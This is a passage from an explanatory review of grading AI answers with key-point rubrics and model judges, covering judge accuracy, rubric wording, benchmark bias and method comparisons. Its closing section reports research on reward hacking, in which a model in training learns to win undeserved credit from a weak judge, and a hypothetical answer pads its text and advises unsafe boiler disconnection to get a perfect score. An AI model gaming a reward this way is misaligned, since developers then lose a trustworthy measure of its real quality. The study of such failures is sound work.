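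The criteria are hard to grade partly because they require professional knowledge. Non-experts who graded 367 of the same criteria agreed with the experts 64.0% of the time (kappa 0.281). GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts 72.5% of the time on that subset (kappa 0.455). A model judge may therefore be a better substitute for an expert than an untrained person is, but it still gets many verdicts wrong.

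Agreement was far higher on the programming benchmark. People and three model judges graded the same 200 criteria, and the models' kappas with the people were 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5. A criterion such as whether the old version of a function is gone leaves less room for opinion than one about the quality of financial advice.

Model judges seem to have improved little at medical grading. In 2025, OpenAI reported a Macro-F1 of about 0.71 between HealthBench's model judge and physicians. Han and Kim took the majority verdict of five judges, including the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, and got 0.681. They used a different sample and ran the judges with little or no reasoning, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Physicians also often disagree with one another about these criteria, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

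In a newer test, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) focused on very long outputs. Two groups of people independently labelled 2,458 pairs, each consisting of a model's output and a key point. About two thirds of the outputs were research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). The rest were records of everything a programming agent did during a task, averaging 49,400 tokens. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the labels, and the researchers rechecked the disagreements against the evidence.

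Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's success rates on the points an output meets and on the points the output misses. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Grader | Research reports | Programming records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| human annotators, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

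The best judges are about as accurate as a trained annotator by this measure, which is good evidence that models can apply clear key points to long texts. The evidence is limited, though, because Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original points as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and a judge would struggle most with those.

The remaining mistakes were mainly of two kinds: judges accepted a fragment of evidence as full coverage, or they required something the key point didn't. In one case, a programming agent had secret instructions never to reveal passwords and never to mention this rule. When the user asked for a secret key, the agent refused but mentioned the rule. The key point was whether the agent had kept its instructions private. The judge passed it because refusing was the right thing to do, even though the agent had revealed one of its instructions.

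The top three judges mostly made different mistakes. Their sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on programming records. GPT-5.4 was too strict with programming agents and often treated optional steps as required, but it was too lenient with research reports. It ranked first of 18 judges on programming and fifth on research, so a developer should test a judge on the kind of output it will grade.

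### Rewording a key point

A criterion's wording can lead to the wrong verdict even when the judge's explanation is correct. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check by Han and Kim, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a reply that consisted entirely of requests for more information. It correctly explained that the reply failed the requirement, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply. The criterion is hard to apply because answering "yes" to whether the reply asks for information means answering "no" to whether it meets the criterion.

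Adding text to a key point can raise or lower agreement between judges and people. Sharma and colleagues found that short examples in the ResearchRubrics criteria raised it by a few percentage points, but having a model expand the criteria lowered it by 15 to 20 points. A short example can clarify what meets a criterion, while longer text may add requirements that the expert never intended.

The judge's general instructions also affect its scores, and stricter wording can correct one judge's leniency but make another too harsh. Peng and colleagues compared their standard prompt with one that required explicit and complete coverage. On a sample of programming records, the stricter prompt raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, a relatively weak judge, by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2 points.

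Han and Kim tested a more systematic approach. If judges disagree about a key point, its wording may be ambiguous. A developer could find such points by comparing judges' verdicts, have a model clarify them, and perhaps get better scores without new human labels. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance and used three datasets that people had already graded. SummEval contains news summaries rated on four qualities, USR contains chatbot replies rated on six, and the HealthBench data contains medical replies graded on 34 shared criteria. All these rubrics apply to many items, so they are less specific than a rubric for one query.

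The procedure worked as follows:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 split the SummEval and USR rubrics into smaller points. With the HealthBench criteria, this made 75 points.
2. Five judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) graded about a fifth of the items on each point.
3. A program picked the points with the most disagreement, taking at most five, and never more than half, of the points for each quality. It picked 23 in all.
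4. Opus 5.5 rewrote each of the 23 once, after reading the items on which the judges had split and the reasons they gave. It added examples where the earlier verdicts supplied suitable ones.
5. The same judges graded the remaining items with the original and the clarified rubrics.

As a control, Opus 5.5 also rewrote 23 points chosen at random from those the program had not picked. Rewriting any points might raise agreement, so the control tests whether it matters which ones a developer rewrites.

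The table shows how closely the judges agreed with each other and with people. Agreement among the judges is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but handles any number of graders. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, Macro-F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's coefficient for USR, so those figures are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Agreement | Original rubric | Disputed points clarified | Random other points clarified |
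|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | between judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| SummEval | with people | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | between judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench | with people | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR | between judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| USR | with people | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, clarifying the disputed points raised agreement between judges by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting other points had almost no effect, so disagreement did identify the points that the judges read differently. Clarifying the disputed points did not detectably change the judges' agreement with human experts, which moved by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

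On the other two datasets, the changes in agreement between judges were too small to count as effects under the rules Han and Kim had set in advance. The HealthBench test was weak because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after clarifying the disputed points than after clarifying the random ones, but each difference could be due to chance.

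Han and Kim suggest that the editing model resolves an ambiguity by choosing one reading, without information about which reading the human graders had in mind. In the boiler rubric, P1 leaves open whether running costs include servicing. The editing model could settle this by writing "compares yearly fuel bills". If the heating engineers who graded the answers had counted servicing, the new wording would make the judges agree on the wrong requirement.

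The clarified rubrics did not make every judge more consistent. On SummEval, the share of repeated scores that differed rose from 8.6% to 11.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 6.2% to 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, even though both judges agreed more with the panel.

The study has limits that matter for query-specific rubrics. Opus 5.5 did the editing and belongs to the same family as three of the five judges, so those three may interpret sentences the way it does. A key point for one question, such as P4 on insulation, is also more concrete than a rule for judging any summary's coherence, so editing might affect it differently. The result is still a strong reason not to use agreement between judges as the only test of whether a rubric has improved. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear points, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those points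 should mean.

### A rubric by another author

Changing the author can change a rubric's requirements as well as its wording. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the tasks and key points for DRBench Pro, on which Claude Opus 5 came first. To see whether the benchmark favoured Claude, Huang and colleagues had a model from another company, Kimi K2.6, rebuild it. They then compared four systems on ten of the new cases and on ten original cases with the same starting articles.

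| System | Mean score, original | Mean score, rebuilt | Mean rank, original | Mean rank, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8% | 40.2% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3% | 37.6% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 34.2% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1% | 25.8% | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The order of the mean scores didn't change, but Claude's lead shrank and its average rank became almost the same as Grok's. Huang and colleagues also divided each gap by the spread of the four scores for that test case, to allow for harder tasks. On that scale, Claude's lead over Grok fell from 0.869 to 0.336, and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 1.546 to 0.807. Claude-written rubrics may therefore have contributed to Claude's lead, but they don't fully explain its first place.

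Ten cases are too few to say how large that part was. The rebuilt benchmark also had different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics. A cleaner test would have several authors write rubrics for the same questions and then grade the same reports with each rubric.

In the *Rubricon* experiments, GPT-5 mini graded the same eight answers to each task with a generated rubric and with an expert's. For the best generated rubrics, Spearman's coefficient between the two sets of scores was 0.428 on average, and its average ranged from 0.385 to 0.516 across the four benchmarks. Two rubrics for the same question can therefore rank its answers quite differently, even with the same judge.

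When there are only eight answers, a few criteria can greatly change how closely two rubrics' scores agree. In one HealthBench task, a user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend who has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and can't breathe properly. Scores from the first generated rubric had a correlation of 0.613 with scores from the physicians' rubric. The correlation fell to 0.420 after the method added four criteria, including one against claiming certainty about the diagnosis. It then rose to 0.925 after the method removed several criteria that a weak or evasive answer could meet, such as not telling the user that the problem would probably go away. This case was chosen as an illustration, and the average improvement was far smaller.

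### Why rankings are steadier than verdicts

In many of these results, individual verdicts are unreliable but the ranking of systems is stable. Averaging explains most of this. Suppose System X meets 60% of all key points, System Y meets 55%, and a judge gets a random 20% of verdicts wrong for both. On average, the judge will credit X with 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 56% of the points and Y with 53%. The errors shrink the gap from five percentage points to three, but X is still ahead.

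This smaller gap shows up reliably only with many verdicts. If the verdicts are independent, X has about a 57% chance of scoring higher on one question with 15 key points and about a 95% chance over 100 such questions.

Adding more questions does not remove an error that favours one system. Suppose system X covers 60% of the key points and system Y covers 55%. The judge makes no random mistakes, but it credits 15% of the points that Y misses, perhaps because Y hints at them in confident language. Y's score becomes 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 61.8%, which is higher than X's 60%. Every additional question makes the wrong ranking look more certain, and running the judge again gives the same result. The Qwen judge's generous scoring of Qwen models may be an error of this kind.

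Rankings also look stable when the systems' scores are far apart. GAMUT scores ranged from about 5% to 59%, so judges could disagree about many verdicts without changing the order of most models. On ResearcherBench, the choice of judge affected whether Gemini was clearly better than OpenAI, but every judge ranked Grok last. Two versions of the same model are harder to rank, so a developer choosing between them needs more evidence than a high rank correlation across very different models.

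### Practices with measured benefits

Repeating each verdict and taking the majority reduces random error. Peng and colleagues found that most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes, and that gains were larger on programming records than on research reports. Extra votes can't fix a mistake that the judge makes every time. A vote among several models might correct more of these mistakes, since the best judges mostly made different ones, but that difference doesn't show how much accuracy would improve.

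Grading one key point at a time helps when the output is long and complicated. On programming records, every judge that Peng and colleagues tested became less accurate when it checked four or five points in one request, often by ten percentage points or more. On research reports, grouping points had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it. A developer could therefore save money by grouping points for reports, after checking a sample, but should be much more careful about doing so for records of an agent's actions.

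Showing a model examples with correct verdicts can also improve its agreement with human graders. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on answers to four university chemistry questions, which human graders had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the graders on 78.0% of 819 verdicts without examples and on 80.7% after seeing five graded answers. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on this task reached 86.8%, which suggests that training is worth considering when a developer has many human grades for the same kind of question.

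Asking the judge to explain its verdict does not always improve the verdict. HealthBench's official grading prompt requires an explanation first, but in Han and Kim's tests it gave a Macro-F1 of 0.619, compared with 0.681 for a prompt that asked only for the score. The prompts differed in other ways, so the explanation may not be the cause. Explanations still help to find faults such as Haiku's reversed verdict, which nobody could have diagnosed from the score alone.

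Developers should also keep the same judge throughout a comparison and report its exact version, as Raghavendra and colleagues recommend. On ResearcherBench, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge raised the score of OpenAI's system by 15 percentage points, though its reports were the same. A developer who changed judges between two versions of a model could mistake such an increase for progress.

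## Key points compared with other ways of grading

Methods for grading open-ended answers differ mainly in two ways. The criteria can be the same for every question or be specific to each one, and the judge can give one overall judgment or a separate verdict on each item.

| | One overall judgment | A separate verdict on each item |
|---|---|---|
| No written criteria | holistic score, pairwise preference | – |
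| Same criteria for every question | generic rubric with described levels | generic rubric with several dimensions |
| Criteria for one question | comparison with a reference answer | yes-or-no checklist, key points |

A holistic score, such as 7 out of 10, is the simplest to ask for, but two graders may disagree about what a 7 means. A generic rubric is meant to settle this by describing each level. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, used one for legal answers, with levels from 0 ("irrelevant") to 4 ("excellent"). An answer gets 2 if it is partly correct with noticeable gaps or minor inaccuracies, and 3 if it is correct and adequate but lacks some nuance. On that scale, Answer A about the boiler might get 3 and Answer B might get 2, but a developer couldn't tell from either number that Answer A left out insulation.

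Prometheus, a language model trained specifically for grading, brought this format to open models in 2023. It reads a description of each score level and a reference answer that deserves the top score. General-purpose models have since overtaken it. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared a later version, Prometheus 2, with five general-purpose models, using the same rubric for student essays. Prometheus 2's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 28.6% of the scale, compared with 11.9% to 13.6% for the other models.

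Other generic rubrics score several dimensions separately. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses ten, including legal grounding, structure and terminology. They total 100 points, and an answer needs 50 to pass. Although these dimensions are generic, the judge also gets a reference solution specific to each case. Many methods mix categories in this way.

A yes-or-no checklist for one question is a simple query-specific rubric, usually without weights or partial credit. Pairwise preference differs most from key points because it shows which of two answers is better but not whether either is good. Comparing every pair among ten answers also takes 45 judgments, while a rubric requires grading each answer once.

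The case for grading by key points depends on three premises: a judge applies specific criteria more accurately than general ones, separate verdicts are less open to bias, and the sum of the verdicts reflects the quality of the answer. The evidence differs for each premise.

### Specific criteria

Dhole and Agichtein compared four levels of detail on HealthBench, and their results support the first premise. But specific criteria do not help if they come from a poor source. Yu, Zhou and colleagues compared WIMPE's key points with three other methods on ten datasets. The table gives Spearman's coefficient between each method's scores and GPT-4o's ranking of the answers, as an unweighted average over the datasets.

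| Method | Average correlation | Datasets on which key points did better |
|---|---|---|
| key points from the reference answer | 0.58 | – |
| one grade on three levels, with the reference answer | 0.41 | 10 of 10 |
| one grade on five levels, generic rubric | 0.40 | 9 of 10 |
| yes-or-no checklist from the question alone | 0.23 | 10 of 10 |

The checklist method from Furuhashi and colleagues (2025) did worse than the generic five-level rubric on every dataset, even though its items were specific to each question. For a question about a contract, such a checklist might require the notice period without stating that it is 60 days, so an answer of 30 days would pass.

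The results in *SCAN* (2025) also depend on where the criteria come from. When DeepSeek-R1 gave each answer a single score, its accuracy was 56.9%. Accuracy rose to 61.3% with criteria that a model wrote directly, and to 64.7% with criteria drawn from a comparison of several models' answers. It reached 69.6% when the judge also saw baseline answers.

The best-known result in favour of key points comes from law. Yu, Seedat and colleagues, most of them at Thomson Reuters, developed a method called DeCE and tested it on 224 questions about US law. For each question, an attorney had written a model answer that separated required information from merely helpful information. DeCE grades an answer in two passes:

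1. For recall, a model turns the required information into a list of criteria and decides whether the answer meets each one.
2. For precision, a model splits the answer into separate elements and decides whether the attorney's full answer supports each one.

Every verdict is yes or no. A formula called F2 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one score, with more emphasis on recall:

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

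An answer that covers all the criteria but has only 40% of its elements supported scores 0.77, while one that covers 40% of the criteria and has every element supported scores 0.45.

Legal experts graded five models' answers to 20 of the questions, 100 answers in all, for recall and precision. The table shows how closely each method's scores matched the experts' scores, measured by Pearson's coefficient, which is 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. GPTScore rates the model's answer on general dimensions, while RAGChecker splits the model's answer and the reference answer into claims and treats all claims as equally important. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers for GPTScore and DeCE and extracted the claims for RAGChecker.

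| Method | Recall | Precision | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GPTScore | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| RAGChecker | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| single grade from 0 to 4 | – | – | 0.35 |

DeCE's advantage over GPTScore is entirely in recall. On precision, a general rating matched the experts just as well as a check of every element did. Key points therefore seem most useful for finding what an answer leaves out. RAGChecker's low figure for recall also suggests that it matters which parts of a reference answer become requirements, and that splitting the answer into parts is not enough.

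Experts reviewed all 979 criteria the model had extracted. They changed 12% of them, rejected seven and added 20. One criterion required an answer to cite either of two court cases, and the experts changed it to also accept any other relevant case that established the same principles. The review took little work, but only because attorneys had already written the answers and marked what was essential.

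### Separate verdicts

The second premise is that a judge who gives one overall score may react to an answer's length, polish or confident tone, and that a narrow question about one item leaves less room for this. There is little direct evidence for it. The closest test is in *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), which used a model to plant one known fault in a deep research system's report or in a record of its steps, leaving everything else unchanged. Two annotators checked that each fault was present. A judge then scored both versions and succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

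Even the best judges succeeded on only 47.5% of the faulty reports when they read the whole text. The next table shows how two judges did when they scored reports whole or one part at a time, with and without a rubric of general dimensions such as relevance and faithfulness to sources.

| Judge | Whole report, no rubric | Whole report, rubric | Parts, no rubric | Parts, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
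| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

Dividing both the text and the criteria worked best. Some of the gain may come from having fewer ties, since a judge failed the test if it gave both versions the same score, and an average of many scores can reflect smaller differences. On records of the systems' steps, dividing the text helped a lot, but adding the rubric did not help further. GPT-5.4 succeeded 56.4% of the time without the rubric and 55.7% with it.

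These results are only indirect evidence for key points, because Wang and colleagues divided the text and used the same dimensions for every question. The planted faults barely changed length or style, so the test shows that judges overlook local faults in a long text, but it did not test whether separate verdicts stop an attractive style from influencing judges. Reading the whole text worked better for some faults, such as a report that drifts from the user's topic.

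Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, reached the opposite conclusion about splitting and recommend giving the judge the whole rubric in one request and asking for one score. Their report covers five judges (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, smaller versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and four benchmarks that experts had graded. The table gives the average error as a share of the scale, with the range across the five judges.

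| Benchmark | What the judge graded | Error, one request | Error, split | Judges that did worse with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | student essays | 11.9–13.6% | 13.6–18.0% | 5 of 5 |
| HarmBench | whether a model carried out a harmful request | 9.8–14.6% | 19.6–38.7% | 5 of 5 |
| TwistDNA | an AI agent's attempts to order DNA | 3.8–10.5% | 7.6–13.1% | 5 of 5 |
| BioTAQ | answers about biology techniques | 12.0–26.3% | 13.6–15.5% | 2 of 5 |

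This is limited evidence against key points, because key points are written for each query. On PERSUADE and HarmBench, a model split a generic rubric into smaller criteria that were the same for every essay or reply. Dev and colleagues then tuned the weights on 85 synthetic examples, and they suspect that the weights overfit those examples. Whether a model complied with a harmful request is also close to a single question, so splitting it into nine gains little.

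BioTAQ is the only one of the four with a separate list of items for each question, and each list has 1 to 22 items. The judge either read the whole list in a single request or checked each item in a separate request. Both conditions used the list, so the comparison tests how to apply key points rather than whether to use them. Separate requests helped Claude 3.5 Haiku and the two smaller GPT models but not the two larger ones, although the confidence intervals overlapped for every judge. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have difficulty applying many criteria at once.

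Their main result is that the single rubric reduces error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker baseline judges (an early version of Prometheus and GPT-4.1 nano), so it also doesn't measure the effect of splitting.

### The sum and overall quality

The third premise is the weakest. A sum of key points measures coverage, and people who choose between two answers may care more about other things. In the legal study, changing what the experts did reversed the result:

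| What the experts gave | Correlation with DeCE | Correlation with the judge's single grade |
|---|---|---|
| separate grades for recall and precision | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| one grade from 0 to 4 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

Each method did better when the experts had graded the same way it did. The two rows also use different answers, since the experts gave single grades only to GPT-4o's answers, but the reversal is too large to ignore. *Thomson* (2026), a later report by DeCE's developers, reports that the method closes most of the gap between a simple model judge and the experts. Given the reversal, this holds when experts grade recall and precision but not when they give an overall grade.

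The two kinds of grade can also rank models differently. On the single grade, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 71.3% of its answers rated "excellent", while a smaller model that Yu, Seedat and colleagues trained on legal texts got 17.0%. Under DeCE, Gemini had very high recall, but the legal model had the highest precision, with a median of about 0.50 against 0.42. The precision figures are probably too low for every model, because a correct citation counts as unsupported if the attorney's answer doesn't mention it.

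*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. One of its four measures, answer recall, is the share of query-specific key points that a report covers. The others measure relevance and the quality of citations. Experts ranked reports by overall preference. In 600 comparisons, answer recall matched their choice 47.3% of the time, and the average of all four measures matched it 51.6%. The experts agreed with each other in only 55.0% of cases, so no measure could be expected to do much better. These figures count a tie as a third possible outcome, so random guessing would score well below 50%.

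In a smaller experiment, the experts also rated how well each report covered what they expected. The table shows how often answer recall gave the same result as each kind of human judgment when comparing two reports.

| Human judgment | Questions close to the expert's field | Questions the expert wrote |
|---|---|---|
| overall preference | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| rating of coverage | 58.3% | 60.0% |

The percentages are rough because they come from only 60 and 75 comparisons, but the difference between the rows is large. The key points measured coverage reasonably well, but coverage was only weakly related to which report the experts preferred. Their reasons varied. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to citations.

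Nugget scores are more strongly related to votes from the public. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used nuggets to grade both answers in about 5,100 battles, in which a user compares two search-based answers and votes. GPT-4.1 drew about 12.5 nuggets per battle from web pages and the two answers. Score differences of 0.07 or less counted as ties. Model A had the higher nugget score in 54.7% of the battles where users voted for it, and model B had the higher score in 52.5% of the battles where users voted for it.

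With three possible outcomes, random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so those figures are further above chance than they may seem. The table covers the 3,475 battles in which the user chose a winner, and compares the nugget scores with GPT-4.1's verdicts when it read both answers and picked one.

| Method | Same winner as the user | Opposite winner | Tie | Same winner, leaving out ties |
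|---|---|---|---|---|
| nugget scores | 1,862 | 817 | 796 | 70% |
| direct comparison | 2,298 | 1,102 | 75 | 68% |

Direct comparison agreed with more votes than nugget scoring, and also contradicted more, because it nearly always named a winner. When they chose a winner, the two methods matched users' votes about equally often. This result slightly favours nugget scoring, since its ties removed many of the closest battles. Still, counting facts predicted votes about as well as a model that could also consider clarity, depth and style.

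### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from comparing methods against different yardsticks.

| Study | Source of the separate criteria | Yardstick | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Seedat and colleagues | required part of an attorney's answer | experts' grades for recall and precision | key points |
| Yu, Seedat and colleagues | the same | experts' single grades | single grade |
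| Yu, Zhou and colleagues | reference answer | GPT-4o's ranking | key points |
| Wang and colleagues | generic dimensions | planted faults | separate verdicts on parts |
| Dev and colleagues, PERSUADE | generic rubric that a model split | experts' overall scores | single score |

Developers should decide what standard to judge a grading method against before choosing the method. If they need to know whether legal advice omits a required condition, they should rely on tests that compare the method's grades with those of experts who looked for omissions. Tests against users' choices are more relevant for predicting which answer users will like, and for that purpose a single score or a direct comparison may work as well as key points and take less work.

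The source of the criteria explains most of the remaining differences in results. Key points did well when they came from an expert's answer or another good reference. Checklists written from the question alone and generic rubrics that a model had split into smaller criteria did badly. Splitting a criterion adds no knowledge about the question, so it can only help if the judge was failing to apply knowledge it already had.

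Whether adding up subcriteria works also depends on the task. A legal question may have six requirements, and an answer can meet some and miss others. The quality of a student essay depends more on how its parts work together, which a sum of subcriteria cannot capture. The experts who graded PERSUADE judged this quality with one overall score.

The choice of judge seems to matter less. Hwang and colleagues repeated their analysis with other judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and with each one, answer recall matched the experts' overall preference between 44.6% and 48.7% of the time. A better judge applies the key points more accurately but still measures only coverage. Small judges may gain more from separate requests, as on BioTAQ. Many of the judges in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have less need for a detailed list, at least when their training covers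 the subject well.

### Suitable and unsuitable questions

*MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses key points for only some questions. A model first decides whether a question is "factoid", meaning that a good answer must contain particular facts or is limited to a narrow range of content. For example, asking whom the Taj Mahal honours and in which century it was built is factoid, but asking for a reply to a friend under pressure is not.

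For a factoid question, a model extracts key points from a reference answer. For each point, a smaller model then estimates the probability that a response implies the point and the probability that the response contradicts it. The score is the first probability minus the second, averaged over all points. For other questions, a model writes five sample answers, from excellent to bad, and a judge uses them as a guide to rank all the responses together.

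Fan, Wang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with human ones on four sets of questions. The figures are Kendall's tau.

| Method | AlignBench | GaokaoBench | ANTIQUE | TREC-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one score per answer | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| comparison of pairs | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| all answers ranked together | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| MinosEval | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
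| MinosEval, with people sorting the questions | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The improvement over ranking all the answers together is small, and on TREC-DL there was none until people sorted the questions into factoid and non-factoid. But correct sorting helped on all four sets, which supports using different methods for the two kinds of question. More than half the questions in AlignBench and GaokaoBench were non-factoid, so key points would be a poor default for a general collection of prompts.

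Key points suit questions where informed people can say in advance what an answer must contain and where omissions do harm. Legal, medical and technical questions often fit. Research questions with several parts often do too, provided the score is treated only as a measure of coverage. The method is also the best choice when a developer needs to know what to fix.

Key points, or nuggets, work less well when a question is open to several readings. In one battle, the user typed only "Potatoes". One model wrote about the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other about varieties and ways to cook them. The first answer had the higher nugget score, but the user preferred the second. Nugget scores disagreed with 19% of user votes on ambiguous queries, compared with 15% on queries that called for a lot of knowledge.

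Creative writing is the clearest case against key-point rubrics. If someone asks for a funny twelve-line poem about a broken boiler, a rubric can check the length, the subject and whether the lines rhyme. But a dull poem can pass all three checks, and requiring particular jokes would penalise poems with better ones. Graders can use the three checks as minimum requirements, then compare the poems that pass directly with one another.

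Many requests fall between the boiler comparison and the boiler poem, and a grader can combine methods for these. Yu, Zhou and colleagues took a fixed weighted average of WIMPE's key-point score and a single grade for the whole answer. The combined score matched GPT-4o's ranking more closely than the key-point score alone on seven of the ten datasets, though the average correlation rose only from 0.58 to 0.60.

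## What the list leaves out

Unless a rubric has points against faults, an answer can add anything at no cost, whether the addition is useful, irrelevant or false.

### A bad answer with a perfect score

Suppose Answer D to the boiler query is twenty paragraphs long. It opens with the invention of refrigeration and the history of gas heating. It gives the running costs in the ninth paragraph and the purchase price in the twelfth. It explains the effect of insulation three times, says that the outdoor unit needs clear space, and recommends a heat pump in the nineteenth paragraph. It also tells the user to save on labour by disconnecting the gas boiler without an engineer.

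Answer D fully meets P1 to P5, so it scores 11 out of 11. The repeated advice on insulation is padding, but the first mention meets P4 and the repeats lose no marks. The history is irrelevant, but no key point covers relevance. Disconnecting a gas boiler without training is dangerous, but advising it contradicts none of the five points, so even a judge that can record contradictions would not penalise it. The recommendation is hard to find, but P2 only requires that it exist. Answer C, which gave only a clear comparison and a recommendation, scored 0.55.

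*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter example. An answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says the city is in Asia. The model-written rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

### Length and coverage

Longer reports tended to score higher in ResearchRubrics. For the Gemini and OpenAI research systems, Sharma and colleagues found correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 between a report's length and its score. Squaring these figures shows that length accounts for only about 6% to 8% of the variation in scores.

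Longer reports may score higher because they cover more, because the judge favours length, or because some prompts invite reports that are both long and easy to score well on. Each system wrote only one report per prompt, so the data cannot separate these explanations. Sharma and colleagues say that telling coverage from bias would take a controlled experiment that varies length while keeping the information the same.

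Even that experiment would not measure how much padding the reports contain. A report that includes every fact a reader needs gets the same score with or without ten more pages that nobody needs. ResearchRubrics does deduct points for tangents and verbosity, but only where the rubric writer added a criterion for them.

### How verdicts become a reward

When a developer grades finished answers, a gap in the rubric matters only if an answer happens to exploit it. Training is a much harder test, because it makes a model more likely to produce whatever raises the score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a common procedure called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

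1. The model in training writes several answers to the same prompt, 16 in this study.
2. A judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on every key point for each answer.
3. A program computes the weighted share of points met, which is the answer's reward.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
5. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

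Suppose four answers earn 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Subtracting the average, 0.6, and dividing by the standard deviation gives adjusted values of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, so the last answer influences training most. If it scored highest by mentioning everything in a long, unfocused text, training also makes such texts more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure.

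### Errors of the judge

A trained model can gain undeserved reward because the judge credits points that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate these two causes. In separate runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts or about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models that took no part in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, later graded the answers with the same rubrics.

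Every 25 training steps, they looked at the points the model had just started to receive credit for. The table shows the share of these points, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Eventually, most of the new credit the weak judge gave was undeserved by the panel's standard. Results on HealthBench, an outside test, support this. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316.

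The judges gave undeserved credit by making familiar grading errors. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for a compound point when the answer covered only one part of it. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or didn't support as required. In the remaining 29%, it accepted content on the right subject that did not make the required claim. These proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many such errors.

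Measured against about 3,200 human expert verdicts in each field, the panel's members had a Macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81, and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.80. Some of the credit that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may therefore have been deserved. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, so a judge that scores only slightly lower on a fixed set of answers can be much worse to train against.

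### Gaps in the rubric

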